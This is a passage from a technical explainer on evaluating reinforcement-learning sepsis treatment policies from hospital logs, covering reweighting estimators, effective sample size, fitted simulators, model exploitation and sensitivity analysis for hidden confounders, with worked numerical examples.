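where $\hat R$ is the predicted reward for the action taken and $\hat V$ is the prediction averaged over the target policy's actions. In the example of 100 patients, suppose the regression predicts a 15% death rate on the high dose. It then expects 3 deaths among the 20 high-dose patients, but there were 4. The extra death has a weight of 5, so the correction adds 5 percentage points and brings the estimate to 20%.

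The doubly robust estimator is so named because, with enough data, either accurate predictions or accurate weights are sufficient. Over a long stay, though, its correction uses the same products of ratios as before. Jiang and Li show that the variance can remain large even with perfect predictions if outcomes depend partly on chance, as survival from sepsis surely does. The estimator can also pass on a bad prediction. Gottesman and colleagues' weighted doubly robust estimates favoured their learned policy over the doctors, but that apparent advantage disappeared when they used weights without a fitted model.

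*Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave large-scale evidence that the choice among these methods could decide the result. It reports 17,550 evaluations on MIMIC-III sepsis data, varying the policy, estimator, reward and patient group. Simple baselines sometimes scored higher than both the learned policies and the doctors. With a reward based on an early-warning score, for instance, weighted importance sampling failed a very easy test by rating random vasopressor dosing (−3.84) above the doctors' actual average (−4.39), where higher is better.

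### An effective sample of two

The problem also affects newer policies. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate doctors' choices among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. At each step, the system draws eight suggestions from the language model, and a second model trained on patient outcomes picks among them. The researchers scored this policy and several others on 500 MIMIC-III patients held out of training, using a scale from −1 (the worst possible result) to +1 (the best).

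| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the doctors' behaviour | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |
| Policy learned in the style of the AI Clinician | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| Separate numerical imitation of the doctors | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.46 |
| Language model with outcome-based selection | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |

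Effective sample size measures how evenly the patients share the weight. If $u_i$ is patient $i$'s share of the total, the usual formula is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i u_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is 500 when 500 patients have equal weight, and 1 when one patient has all the weight. Gottesman and colleagues used the term for the number of patients with non-zero weight, which is never smaller than the measure used here and can be much larger. For the language-model policy, one patient had two thirds of the total weight.

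Several of the doubly robust estimates are implausible. The estimate for random doses is worse than if every patient had died. The estimate for the numerical imitation corresponds to a death rate of roughly 75%, although the network imitates doctors who lost only 15% of these patients. Pei and colleagues explain that small departures from the estimated behaviour policy compound over a stay, so even imitation leads to extreme weights. They also cite a 2024 sepsis study by Lee and colleagues in which 2,531 admissions gave an effective sample size of 3.33.

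Pei and colleagues' main result is that the language-model policy beats the doctors by 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The effective sample size of 1.9 makes this less convincing than it looks. They computed the interval by resampling the same 500 patients while holding the fitted models fixed, so it leaves out errors in those models. They put more trust in the result because the fitted Q estimate also favors the language-model policy. But, as they acknowledge, the doubly robust estimate uses the same fitted Q predictions, so the agreement is weaker support than two independent methods would give. They do not present the gain as a reduction in deaths.

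Dutta, Liu and Tang argue in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* that effective sample size is an approximation suited to weighted importance sampling. Its formula contains only weights, so it ignores how much outcomes vary, and it does not measure the error of fitted Q evaluation. It should therefore not be treated as a general score for reliability. Dutta, Liu and Tang recommend reporting the width of confidence intervals and using simulations to check how often such intervals contain the true value.

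Their argument is right, but it does not make estimates like those in the table reliable. A very low effective sample size is still a good reason to distrust a reweighted estimate, though a high one is little evidence that the estimate is sound. The doctors' row reaches the maximum of 500 only because the target policy and the behaviour model are identical, which makes every ratio 1 whether or not the model describes the doctors correctly. Interval width can also mislead, since Pei and colleagues' interval is fairly narrow despite the concentrated weights. Checking coverage in simulation helps, provided the simulation resembles the hospital.

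### Guessing the doctors' probabilities

We have assumed so far that the behaviour policy is known. In a hospital, the analyst has to estimate how likely doctors were to give each dose, and then divide by that estimate. If the true probability is 0.70 and the estimate is 0.64, the ratio at that step is about 9% too high. The same error at 13 steps makes the weight more than three times its correct value.

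Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured this effect in a toy navigation task with 15 steps. An average error of 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could make the estimate of the policy's value wrong by more than 50%. On sepsis records, they compared a neural network with a simpler model that looks up what doctors did for the most similar patients. The network was less accurate, especially for the sickest patients, who were the smallest group.

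That comparison judged the models against a look-up of similar patients, which probably favoured the look-up model. In a second, fairer test, Raghu and colleagues split the patients into two groups and used one group's records to estimate the other's average outcome, which they already knew. When they split patients at random, a weighted estimator had a mean squared error of 2.48 with the look-up model and 4.04 with the network. With a doubly robust estimator, the difference almost vanished because the fitted predictions dominated the result.

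More accurate probabilities do not always make the weights less extreme. Luo and colleagues found that the smallest estimated probabilities, which produce the largest weights, also tended to have the largest errors. When they applied a standard method for calibrating the behaviour model, the extreme weights became even larger. This doesn't contradict Raghu and colleagues, because a correct estimate of a tiny probability still produces a large weight, and correcting the estimate doesn't add the patients missing from the log.

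Reweighting with an estimated behaviour policy can work better than reweighting with the true one. Suppose doctors in the example chose the high dose with probability 0.25, but by chance only 20 of the 100 patients received it. The true probability gives each of them a weight of 4, so they stand in for only 80 patients and the estimated death rate is 16%. The observed frequency gives each a weight of 5, so they stand in for all 100. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, prove that in large samples using an estimated policy reduces the variance of ordinary importance sampling over many steps, and that a behaviour model using more of the patient's history reduces it further. However, bias increases in small samples. The proof also assumes that the ratio at each step has a fixed limit and that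 the model can represent the true behaviour policy. These assumptions are hard to meet with hospital data.

The choice of behaviour model can also change the effective sample size, because the weights depend on the probabilities that model estimates. An analyst who tries several models and reports only the largest effective sample size could make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

### Asking less of the log

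The simplest remedy is to evaluate only policies that stay close to what doctors already do. Gottesman and colleagues recommend considering only decisions with enough data, and they doubt that a log can reveal an excellent treatment strategy that nobody has tried. This means giving up on dramatic discoveries, but modest changes to practice can still save lives, and a log is much more likely to show whether they do.

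Pei and colleagues applied this idea at a second hospital, in Beijing, with 571 patients. They blended each policy with a model of the local doctors' behaviour until no ratio exceeded 20 and no patient had more than a tenth of the weight in a validation group. They also required an effective sample size of at least ten at every step. The language-model policy's estimated advantage over the doctors was only 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, which includes zero. The stricter method may not fully explain the smaller gain, because the patients were different and the test covered only vasopressors. The estimate also describes the blended policy, so a hospital that deployed the original one could not rely on it.

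A second remedy is to use stochastic policies, which give some probability to several actions, so that more patients have non-zero weights. Gottesman and colleagues suggest that this could also suit hospitals, since a system might show doctors several reasonable options and let them choose. The evaluation would then have to reflect how doctors choose among those options.

Analysts often use an easier version, described by Tang and Wiens in their 2021 comparison, that softens a deterministic policy only for the evaluation. The softened policy follows the original recommendation with probability 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 over the other actions. With 25 actions, each alternative gets a probability of about 0.0004, so a patient whose doctor disagreed with the recommendation even once usually still has a negligible weight. The softened policy would also depart from the original at least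 once in about 12% of 13-step stays. Tang and Wiens consider the values of the two policies usually close enough, which is reasonable for comparing averages but less so for a claim about rare harms.

The third remedy adds information that the log does not contain. Tang and Wiens (2023) propose asking experts what would probably have happened if a recorded patient had received a different treatment. Adding the answers as new cases causes bias. In their example, half of all cases have a reward of 1 and half have a reward of 0, whatever the action. Adding one annotation for the first kind makes it look twice as common as the second, and the estimate rises from the correct 0.5 to two thirds. They instead split each recorded case's weight between what happened and what the expert predicts, so the mix of patients stays the same. An action then needs support from either the log or an annotation.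 In toy problems and a simulator inspired by healthcare, their method outperformed ordinary importance sampling, even with imperfect annotations.

For sepsis, it is hard to find someone who can supply the annotations. The expert has to predict a patient's outcome after a dose that nobody gave, assuming that the target policy makes all the later decisions. Tang and Wiens also explore an easier version, in which the expert assumes that ordinary care follows. Even then, doctors disagree about what these doses do, which is partly why researchers turned to learned policies. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to produce the annotations for problems with a single decision. That makes annotations much cheaper, but they are still predictions about a dose the patient never received.

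## Does simulating with a fitted model fix the problem?

Reweighting fails on long stays because hardly any recorded patient received the target policy's doses from beginning to end. A fitted simulator can base one step on some patients and the next step on others, so it can simulate courses of treatment that nobody in the log received. This largely removes the variance problem, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

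### Running the policy in a model

Tang and Wiens describe the procedure, called model-based evaluation. The analyst uses the log to estimate transitions, rewards and when cases end, by counting if there are finitely many states and usually with a regression or a neural network if the measurements are continuous. The analyst then runs the target policy on simulated patients until they die, go home or reach a maximum number of steps, and uses their average result as the estimate.

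A fitted model can use much more of the data. In the earlier example, doctors matched the policy with probability 0.7 at each of 13 steps, which left about 37 of 3,855 patients with any weight. The 3,855 patients have about 50,000 recorded steps between them, and the model can learn from all of the roughly 35,000 steps in which the doctor gave the dose that the policy would have given.

Noise from the simulation itself is even easier to remove, by simulating more patients. With 2.5 million simulated patients, the number the AI Clinician's developers ran, the margin of error on the model's death rate is about 0.05 percentage points. But that margin covers only the simulation noise. If the model is wrong about what a dose does, more runs only estimate the wrong death rate more precisely. Bias has then replaced variance, and a confidence interval computed from the runs doesn't capture it.

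Some of the bias comes from choices that look like technical details. Tang and Wiens note that analysts with continuous data often predict only the average change in a patient's condition, because sampling from the possible changes makes the runs noisier. That simplification is bad for judging safety. Suppose a dose leaves blood pressure at 75 mmHg in nine out of ten patients but drops it to 45 in the tenth. The average is 72, so no simulated patient's pressure falls dangerously low. The maximum number of steps also matters, because any harm that would happen after the cut-off isn't counted.

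### How errors add up over a stay

The simulation lemma limits how wrong the estimate can be. It measures the model's error in a single step by total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its true probability. If 20% of patients get worse in the next four hours and the model predicts 19%, with everything else correct, the distance is one percentage point.

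Now suppose that the distance is at most 1% at every step, and picture a real and a simulated patient who start in the same state under the same policy. Because the two distributions share at least 99% of their probability, one can pair the patients so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 0.99. If they do, the policy faces the same situation in both worlds, and the argument applies again. After 20 steps, the two patients have had identical courses with probability at least $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82. The model and reality can disagree about harm only in the remaining cases, so the chance of harm can be wrong by up to about 18 percentage points. For an error of $\delta$ per step over $H$ steps, the general limit is

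$$\left|P_{\text{real}}(\text{harm}) - P_{\text{model}}(\text{harm})\right| \le 1-(1-\delta)^H$$

This argument follows *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024). Older proofs in effect added up the errors, which gives 20 points here and an impossible 200 points over 200 steps, where the formula above gives 87.

The limit is a worst case, but a simple mistake can reach it. Suppose a treatment kills 1% of patients at every step, and a simulator omits this danger but is otherwise perfect. The simulator is wrong by exactly 1% per step. Over 20 steps, it shows no deaths from the treatment, when 18% of patients would die. Guaranteeing an error below a tenth of a percentage point over the same 20 steps would require a model accurate to about 0.005% per step.

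Hospital logs are far too small to reduce the error to even 1%. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas) presents a public simulator built from the MIMIC-III records in much the same way as the AI Clinician's transition table. It has 716 states and 25 treatments, or 17,900 combinations. Its roughly 17,000 patients contributed about 13 steps each, so the average combination has around 13 records. With 13 records, the estimate of an event whose true probability is 20% is typically off by about 11 percentage points. Reducing that error to one point would take about 1,600 records for each combination.

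Errors from small samples go in both directions, and they partly cancel for a policy chosen before looking at the log. A model with inaccurate individual entries can therefore still give a reasonable average for such a policy. The errors cancel much less reliably when the policy was learned from the same entries.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bounds how badly a flawed model can misrank policies. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, the model is wrong by at most 1% per step, and the scoring looks about 20 steps ahead. The guarantee then rules out only large reversals, in which one policy scores higher by more than about 3.2 points in the model and the other scores higher by more than about 3.2 points in reality. The paper also proves that, where policies can vary smoothly, a model that doesn't order all of them exactly as they rank in reality must reverse at least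 one pair, unless it gives every policy the same score. However, the reversed pair may differ by a trivial amount, and the paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

### Accuracy where the policy goes

The 1% in the lemma has to hold in the situations that the target policy reaches, not just in those that make up most of the log. The model's accuracy can differ greatly between the two.

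Suppose doctors gave a certain high dose in 1,000 of 100,000 logged steps, and a model is perfect for every other dose but completely wrong for this one. The model will be right on about 99% of held-out records from the same hospital, but it will be wrong at every step for a policy that always gives the high dose. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) argues for this reason that average predictive accuracy is the wrong target for a simulator, and recommends weighting error by how often the policies of interest visit each situation. That is the right measure, but a log of doctors' decisions may contain few examples of the situations those policies visit most.

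When the log has no records of an action, a simulator has to rely on something other than data to predict the action's effect. A neural network generalises from the nearest cases. If most patients who went untreated were fairly healthy and recovered, it may well predict recovery for a very sick patient who goes untreated. A tabular simulator needs an explicit rule, and Choudhary and colleagues chose a convenient one for ICU-Sepsis: if a policy orders a dose that doctors rarely or never gave in some state, the simulator substitutes one of the more common doses at random.

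ICU-Sepsis replaces doses that no doctor would give in a particular state with ordinary ones. This sensibly lets standard learning software run without inventing the effects of unknown treatments, but it would make a safety test unreliable. A policy could order a massive overdose, and the simulated patient would receive an ordinary dose. Partly for this reason, a policy that picks doses at random in ICU-Sepsis has a survival rate of 78%, the same as the simulated doctors.

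### A simulator with no deaths

Gottesman and colleagues compared model-based estimates with reweighted ones on their sepsis patients, 21% of whom died. They gave +100 for survival and −100 for death, and discounted the reward by 5% for every four-hour step before it arrived. For an average stay of 13 steps and a death rate $m$, a policy's value is then roughly

$$0.95^{13}\,\bigl(100(1-m) - 100m\bigr)$$

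With the real death rate, this comes to about 30, which matches their estimate for the doctors. If nobody died, it would be about 50. The fitted model valued the learned policy at about 70, which would require every patient to survive and stays to be roughly half as long as they were.

As theory predicts, the model-based estimates varied much less than the reweighted ones when Gottesman and colleagues divided the patients differently. An analyst who looked only at this variation would have most trusted the least accurate estimate. Part of this imaginary benefit may have arisen because the researchers' policies tended to give the sickest patients minimal treatment, which hardly any such patients in the log had received.

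Another reason for doubt is that the learned policies are unstable. After re-clustering into 100 states, agreement on treatment was only 26%, and with 200 states it fell to 14%. Each clustering produces a different simulator from the same records, and each simulator has its own best policy. These policies could still be similar in quality, since several doses may be about equally good for a patient. But when two of them recommend very different doses for the same patient, the log gives little reason to prefer either.

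Summary figures for a simulator's overall behaviour can apparently be stable even if its treatment recommendations for individual patients are not. Choudhary and colleagues built 30 versions of ICU-Sepsis from different random starts and found no significant differences in the properties they examined.

### Why optimisation makes it worse

A model's errors do the most damage when people use the same model both to find a policy and to judge it. A learning algorithm chooses whatever scores highest, which can be a good action or one the model overrates. The more actions and policies the algorithm compares, the more chances it has to find one that is overrated. Researchers call this model exploitation.

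Small samples alone can make a fitted model overestimate a policy's safety. Suppose 77% of patients in a given state survive whatever dose they receive, and the log contains eight uncommon doses with five patients each. The chance that all five patients on a given dose survived is $0.77^5$, or 27%. The chance that this happened for at least one of the eight doses is 92%. An algorithm that optimizes using the observed survival rates will then pick such a dose and predict 100% survival. With 20 patients per dose, the chance that any of the eight doses has no deaths falls to about 4%.

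Choudhary and colleagues ran what amounts to a test of this effect. ICU-Sepsis raises the AI Clinician's threshold for including a treatment from five records to 20. They also built a variant with the old threshold and computed the best possible policy in each simulator. In the real data, 77% of patients survived and the average stay was 13.3 steps.

| | ICU-Sepsis (threshold 20) | Variant (threshold 5) |
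|---|---|---|
| Survival, random doses | 78% | 74% |
| Survival, doctors' policy | 78% | 77% |
| Survival, best policy | 88% | 96% |
| Average stay, best policy | 11.0 steps | 24.8 steps |

Making more treatments available will inevitably raise the best policy's score somewhat, but the variant's estimate that better use of two familiar treatments could cut deaths from 23% to 4% is hard to believe. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that the policy exploits rare actions that happened to turn out well. To check, they made randomly chosen actions unavailable and scored the policies again. The scores varied more in the variant, as expected if its best policy depends on a few lucky entries.

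The higher threshold reduces exploitation but may not end it. A survival rate of 88% still implies 45% fewer deaths than under the simulated doctors, while the AI Clinician's own team expected a reduction of about 10%. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using ICU-Sepsis to draw conclusions about treating patients. For example, they note that vasopressor doses should change gradually, but a policy based only on the current state may change them abruptly. Their simulator is meant for comparing learning algorithms. For that purpose its table is correct by definition, so a high score is evidence that an algorithm is good at solving the table.

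Neural simulators have the same weakness. In *Sepsis World Model*, Kiani, Wang and Xu (2019) trained networks on MIMIC records to predict a patient's next state, whether the stay would end, and the outcome. The network that predicted whether the stay would end was right 97% of the time, but if stays last 13 steps, always predicting that the patient stays is right 92% of the time. Policies trained inside the simulator with a reward only for survival settled on nearly the same treatment for everyone, and the simulated stays became very short. Kiani and colleagues suspected that the simulator had overfitted to a few treatments with good outcomes. Rewarding improvements in organ function and blood tests during the stay produced a more realistic mix of treatments, but the stays remained too short.

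Exploitation doesn't always happen. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps between predicted and actual rewards when a program used a learned model to swing a simulated two-link pendulum upright. The program planned only a short way ahead and replanned after every step, so errors had little time to build up before a new observation corrected them. This is encouraging for control, but it covers one simple task. It also doesn't carry over to safety testing, because a test of what happens over 20 steps has to simulate all 20 without new observations to correct the errors.

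Choosing the best of several finished policies also inflates the winner's score. Suppose an analyst scores 500 equally good policies, and chance typically moves each score by 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the top score will be about 6 points too high on average. Policies learned from one log share many of their errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows as more candidates are added. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a learned simulator may be good enough to rank policies and still be unsafe to optimise against.

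### Ensembles and pessimism

The usual defence is to find where the model is unreliable and keep the policy away from those regions. An ensemble, which is a set of models fitted to different samples of the log or from different random starts, can help find them. The models' predictions should agree where there is plenty of data and diverge where there is little.

Pessimistic methods turn that spread into a penalty. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes two influential examples from 2020. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward that increases with the model's uncertainty, and MOReL ends the simulated run with a bad result when the policy enters an uncertain region, which discourages it from going there. Jamieson explains the theoretical advantage in a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning. If an algorithm takes the fitted model at face value, errors about both the policy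 it chooses and the best policy can hurt its performance. With proper pessimism, only uncertainty about the best policy does, because the penalty offsets the model's overrating of other policies.

The same idea lets an analyst report harm more honestly, as a range. Suppose the analyst simulates 10,000 patients and stops each run as soon as it enters a situation with too few records. If 200 patients die before that point and 1,500 runs stop early, the death rate is between 2% and 17%. The range is wide because the log doesn't contain the information to narrow it. Continuing the 1,500 runs would give a single figure, but its place in that range would depend largely on the model's extrapolation rather than on the records.

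Even this range is valid only if the model is right wherever it has plenty of records. Ensembles are poor at checking that, because models fitted to the same log share its gaps and mistakes, so they can agree closely and all be wrong. For example, in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) refitted their model to 100 resampled versions of the MIMIC-III data and used the spread to test doctors' decisions. The method rated 69.9% of those decisions worse than its own recommendation, with 99% confidence. Yet its estimates showed no significant difference in value between the doctors' policy and one that gave no vasopressors and almost no fluid.

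Liu and colleagues say that resampling can't detect bias in the data, so it would be rash to conclude that most intensive-care doctors are usually wrong and that doing nothing would be just as good. They explain that when a state mixes very sick patients with healthier ones, light treatment looks good because the healthier patients were treated less and did better. Every resampled log contains the same mixture, so all 100 models repeat the error. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by considering treatments and outcomes when grouping patients, but some mixing remained.

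*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that limited data are compatible with many different models of the world, and that a pessimistic algorithm that penalises everything unfamiliar rules out good policies along with bad ones. For a hospital, this is probably an acceptable tradeoff. A more basic limit is that pessimism produces a more cautious policy, but someone still has to check whether that policy is safe.

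Restricting the policy to doses that doctors often gave is cruder but easier to check, and the drop from 96% to 88% in ICU-Sepsis suggests that it removes a good deal of false optimism. But the restriction applies to each step separately, so the policy can still choose a sequence of common doses that no patient received. The state may not contain enough of the patient's history to reveal this.

Dann and colleagues propose to repair the simulator instead. Their method searches for the policy for which the simulator's predictions differ most from reality, collects real data in the states that policy visits, refits the simulator and repeats. In simple control tasks, it reduced prediction errors in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. This addresses the problem directly, but it requires running policies in the real world that were chosen because the simulator may be wrong about them,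 and the simulator was supposed to avoid testing such policies on patients.

### Judging the policy in a second model

An analyst can at least avoid evaluating a policy in the same model that produced it. Tang and Wiens recommend splitting the log, learning the candidate policies from one part and scoring them on the other. For a simulator, this means building a second model from patients whose data were not used in training. A dose that looked very effective in the first model because five patients happened to survive will probably look ordinary in the second. If the analyst uses the second model to choose among many candidates, its scores become inflated too, and the chosen policy has to be scored again using a third group of patients.

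A fresh split of the data removes the effect of luck, but not errors that both halves share. The second group of patients had the same doctors, the same missing measurements and usually the same definitions of states and doses. A model from another hospital, built by other people with different assumptions, is a harder test, though it may share some of these faults. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends independent physical evaluation in addition to simulated scores, which is good advice where a trial is acceptable.

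Different methods can agree and still be wrong. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) used an artificial sepsis environment in which the true value of each policy could be calculated. The model-based and reweighted estimates both favoured a learned policy over the clinicians' policy, but the learned policy was worse.

Oberst and Sontag suggest using the fitted model to choose which patients' charts doctors review. For each recorded patient, their method simulates what would have happened under the new policy, given what did happen, and doctors can then read the charts of the patients for whom the difference is largest. If the model predicts that a patient who died would have left the hospital alive after a change that no doctor thinks could have helped, the doctors have found a fault in the model. The method can't settle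 who would have lived, because many causal models fit the same transition probabilities but imply different outcomes for an individual patient. Oberst and Sontag choose among these models with an assumption that seems reasonable but that no data can test.

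## What happens when the log omits a cause?

If the log omits something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, an analyst can apply every method described so far correctly and still choose the more dangerous policy. Unlike the errors that too little data can cause in reweighting and fitted models, this problem would remain even with unlimited data.

### Two hospitals with the same log

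Suppose a hospital has 2,000 similar-looking patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. The drug helps both groups, raising survival from 30% to 50% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones.

| | Treated | Of whom survived | Untreated | Of whom survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 450 | 100 | 30 |
| Mild | 100 | 95 | 900 | 810 |
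| All | 1,000 | 545 | 1,000 | 840 |

If the log doesn't include severity, the analyst sees only the bottom row. Survival is 54.5% with the drug and 84% without it, so the drug looks harmful. But treating everyone would save 72.5% of patients (500 severe and 950 mild), while treating no one would save 60% (300 severe and 900 mild).

Reweighting doesn't help, because without severity in the log, doctors seem to treat a random half of all patients. Each treated patient therefore gets a weight of 2, and the estimated survival rate for treating everyone is 54.5%. A simulator fitted to the log also predicts 54.5%, because 545 of the 1,000 treated patients survived. The doubly robust estimator, which combines reweighting with the simulator, gives the same estimate. The simulator would even pass a test on new records, because about 545 of the next 1,000 treated patients would survive.

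If the log included severity, reweighting would work. Each treated severe patient would get a weight of 1/0.9 and each treated mild patient a weight of 1/0.1. The 450 severe survivors would count as 500 and the 95 mild survivors as 950, which gives the correct 72.5%.

Doctors at a second imaginary hospital toss a coin to decide who gets the drug. Here the drug is harmful. Every patient, however severe their illness, has a 54.5% chance of surviving with it and an 84% chance without it. Out of 2,000 patients, about 1,000 receive the drug and 545 of them survive, while 840 of the other 1,000 survive. The log is the same as the first hospital's, but the right decision here is to withhold the drug rather than give it.

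The two hospitals produce the same records equally often, so no analysis of the log can tell them apart. A million more patients would only make the 54.5% and the 84% more precise. Finding out which hospital the log came from requires asking the doctors how they decide or running a randomised trial.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a simulated example of this false precision, in which owners decide when to replace an engine. Owners were more likely to keep engines of a grade that wore out quickly, and the log omitted the grade. Over 20 runs with 2,000 histories each, the average estimate of a policy's value was 4.75, with a standard error of 0.004. The true value was 5.34. When the log included the grade, the estimate was off by only about 0.01.

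In both of these examples the omission makes an action look worse than it is, but an omission can also make an action look better. If doctors withhold a drug from patients they expect to die, the patients who receive it will survive more often, and a useless or harmful drug may appear to save lives.

### A policy that stopped treatment too soon

The usual estimates favoured the wrong policy in Oberst and Sontag's artificial sepsis environment, where the log omitted two causes. Each simulated patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. Doctors can use antibiotics, vasopressors and a ventilator. A patient dies if at least three vital signs are abnormal at once, and goes home when all four are normal and treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

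Oberst and Sontag logged 1,000 simulated patients, treated by simulated doctors who had complete information, including which patients had diabetes. The doctors followed the best possible policy but departed from it at random 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag deleted glucose and diabetes from the log, fitted a table of transition counts, and computed the best policy for that table. They scored a discharge as 1, a death as −1, and a patient still in hospital after 20 steps as 0. They repeated the experiment 100 times with new patients, and did the same with nothing deleted.

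| Average score | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Learned policy, reweighted estimate (training patients) | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Learned policy, reweighted estimate (new patients) | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Learned policy, fitted-model estimate | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Learned policy, true score | −0.27 | −0.19 |

With the two variables hidden, the fitted model predicted that at least 81% of patients would go home, but deaths actually outnumbered discharges. The model's estimates fell between 0.57 and 0.96 in 95% of the runs, so they were consistently and badly wrong. The reweighted estimates on new patients were closer on average but ranged from −0.92 to 0.99, nearly the whole scale.

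The fitted model was also far too optimistic when nothing was hidden (right-hand column), so hidden variables were only part of the problem. The difference between the columns doesn't measure the effect of hiding variables, because restoring them also increases the number of states from 144 to 1,440, which spreads the same 1,000 patients much more thinly. Oberst and Sontag say the effects of hidden causes and small samples are hard to separate here.

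Their simulations of individual recorded patients, which hold chance fixed for each patient, are better evidence of the omission's effect. Their model adds a random number to the logarithm of each possible next state's probability, and the state with the highest total occurs. The method draws random numbers that would have produced the recorded course, then reuses them with the probabilities for the new treatment. A patient's outcome can change only to one that the new treatment makes more likely relative to the recorded outcome.

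About 10% of the recorded patients died but, according to the model, would have gone home under the learned policy. Oberst and Sontag plotted one such patient, whose glucose had been dangerously low at several points. The policy would have stopped treatment at those points, and the model predicted a quick discharge.

The reason is that abnormal glucose is fairly rare. In the log, when the other three vital signs were normal and doctors stopped treatment, the patient usually went home. But the doctors could see the glucose reading before they stopped treatment, and the policy did not receive it. The model learned that stopping treatment leads to discharge, when it was partly a sign that the patient was already well.

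A doctor with the patient's chart would notice the low glucose at once, so this kind of review is well worth doing. But it worked because the chart contained a reading that the model lacked. If nobody had recorded the glucose, the doctor would have had much less evidence of the problem.

### Putting a limit on the hidden cause

Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption of no hidden cause with an assumption about how strong a hidden cause could be. One common version limits its influence on decisions with a number called gamma, written Γ. Take two patients with identical records up to some point, $h$, who differ in something unrecorded, $u$ for one and $u'$ for the other. For any two treatments $a$ and $a'$, the assumption is that

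$$\frac{\pi_b(a \mid h,u)\,/\,\pi_b(a' \mid h,u)}{\pi_b(a \mid h,u')\,/\,\pi_b(a' \mid h,u')} \le \Gamma$$

The odds of getting one treatment instead of the other differ between the two patients by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ is 1, the hidden cause has no influence on treatment. If Γ is 2 and one patient has a 50% chance of getting a given treatment, the other patient's chance of getting it is between 33% and 67%.

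For the first hospital, this turns the estimate into a range. To know how many patients would survive if everyone were treated, the analyst needs to know how the untreated half would have done on the drug. With Γ at 1, they would have survived at the same rate as the treated half, 54.5%, or odds of about 1.2 to 1. With Γ at 2, their odds could be up to twice as high, 2.4 to 1, or a survival rate of about 71%. Averaging the two halves' survival rates gives an upper limit of 63%. The other limits come from the same calculation.

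| Γ | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% | 84% |
| 2 | 46–63% | 78–88% |
| 5 | 37–70% | 68–90% |
| 10 | 33–73% | 59–91% |

The ranges first overlap when Γ is about 4.4, the difference between treating 68% of one hidden group and 32% of the other. With any lower limit on Γ, an analyst would firmly conclude that the drug does harm. The doctors in the first hospital treated 90% and 10%, which are odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, so the true Γ was 81. An analyst who considered 3 a generous limit would have confidently rejected a drug that saves lives.

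As Γ grows without limit, the ranges widen to 27–77% and 42–92%, which hold without any assumption about how doctors decide.

### One decision or every decision

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) extended this approach to sequences of decisions in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*. They found that even a weak hidden cause can heavily bias the estimate of a policy's performance if it affects every decision.

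In one example, half of patients recover whether or not they are treated. Doctors have a faint sense of who will recover and treat those patients slightly more often. With Γ at 2, they might treat 59% of the patients who will recover at each step and 41% of the others. To evaluate a policy of always treating, an analyst looks at patients who were treated every time. Among them, 59% recover after one decision, 85% after five and 99% after 13, although the policy's true recovery rate is always 50%.

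If a hidden cause could shift each of 13 decisions by a factor of 1.5, a patient's weight in the reweighted estimate could be wrong by a factor of up to 195. Ranges around the estimate must allow for errors this large, so they quickly become too wide to use.

The ranges are much more useful if the unrecorded cause affects only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues tested this in Oberst and Sontag's sepsis environment, with stays of up to five steps. They compared a policy that gave antibiotics at the start with one that didn't, and both chose the best treatment from then on. An unrecorded condition influenced the doctors' first decision about antibiotics, with a true Γ of 5, and nothing unrecorded influenced later decisions. Their method searches for the least favourable outcomes consistent with the log and the assumed Γ. It correctly showed that starting with antibiotics was better for any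 assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder method, which multiplies or divides each patient's weight by Γ, showed this only up to 1.75.

A second simulation compared two plans for autistic children who speak very little: using a speech-generating device from the start, or trying language therapy first and adding the device after 12 weeks for children who progressed slowly. Clinicians' unrecorded impressions influenced who got the device at 12 weeks, with a true Γ of 2. In one version, the ordinary estimate made the therapy-first plan look better although it was worse, and the range correctly showed that a hidden cause could explain the apparent advantage. In another version, the therapy-first plan was better, and the analysis confirmed this for limits on Γ up to 4.2. So at least when its assumptions hold, the method can support approving a good policy as well as withholding approval from a bad one.

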